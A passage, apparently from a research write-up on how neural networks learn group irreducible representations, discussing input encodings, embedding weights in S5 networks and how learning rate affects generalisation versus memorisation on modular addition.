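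The input encoding can reverse the order that Marchetti and colleagues predict, but it cannot explain the S5 results, because those networks receive one-hot inputs. The networks' look-up tables, however, add an extra set of weights between the input and the neurons. These weights change how quickly each irrep grows, though not what the network can compute, and none of the three theoretical models includes them.

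When data are scarce, even the learning rate can affect whether a network learns irreps. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, Tian found that networks learned the group's irreps at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. Tian attributes this to larger steps, which let a neuron jump from a peak that generalises to a higher one that does not. If larger irreps have less stable peaks on a partial table, as the sampling theorem suggests, the learning rate could also affect which irreps an S5 network learns.
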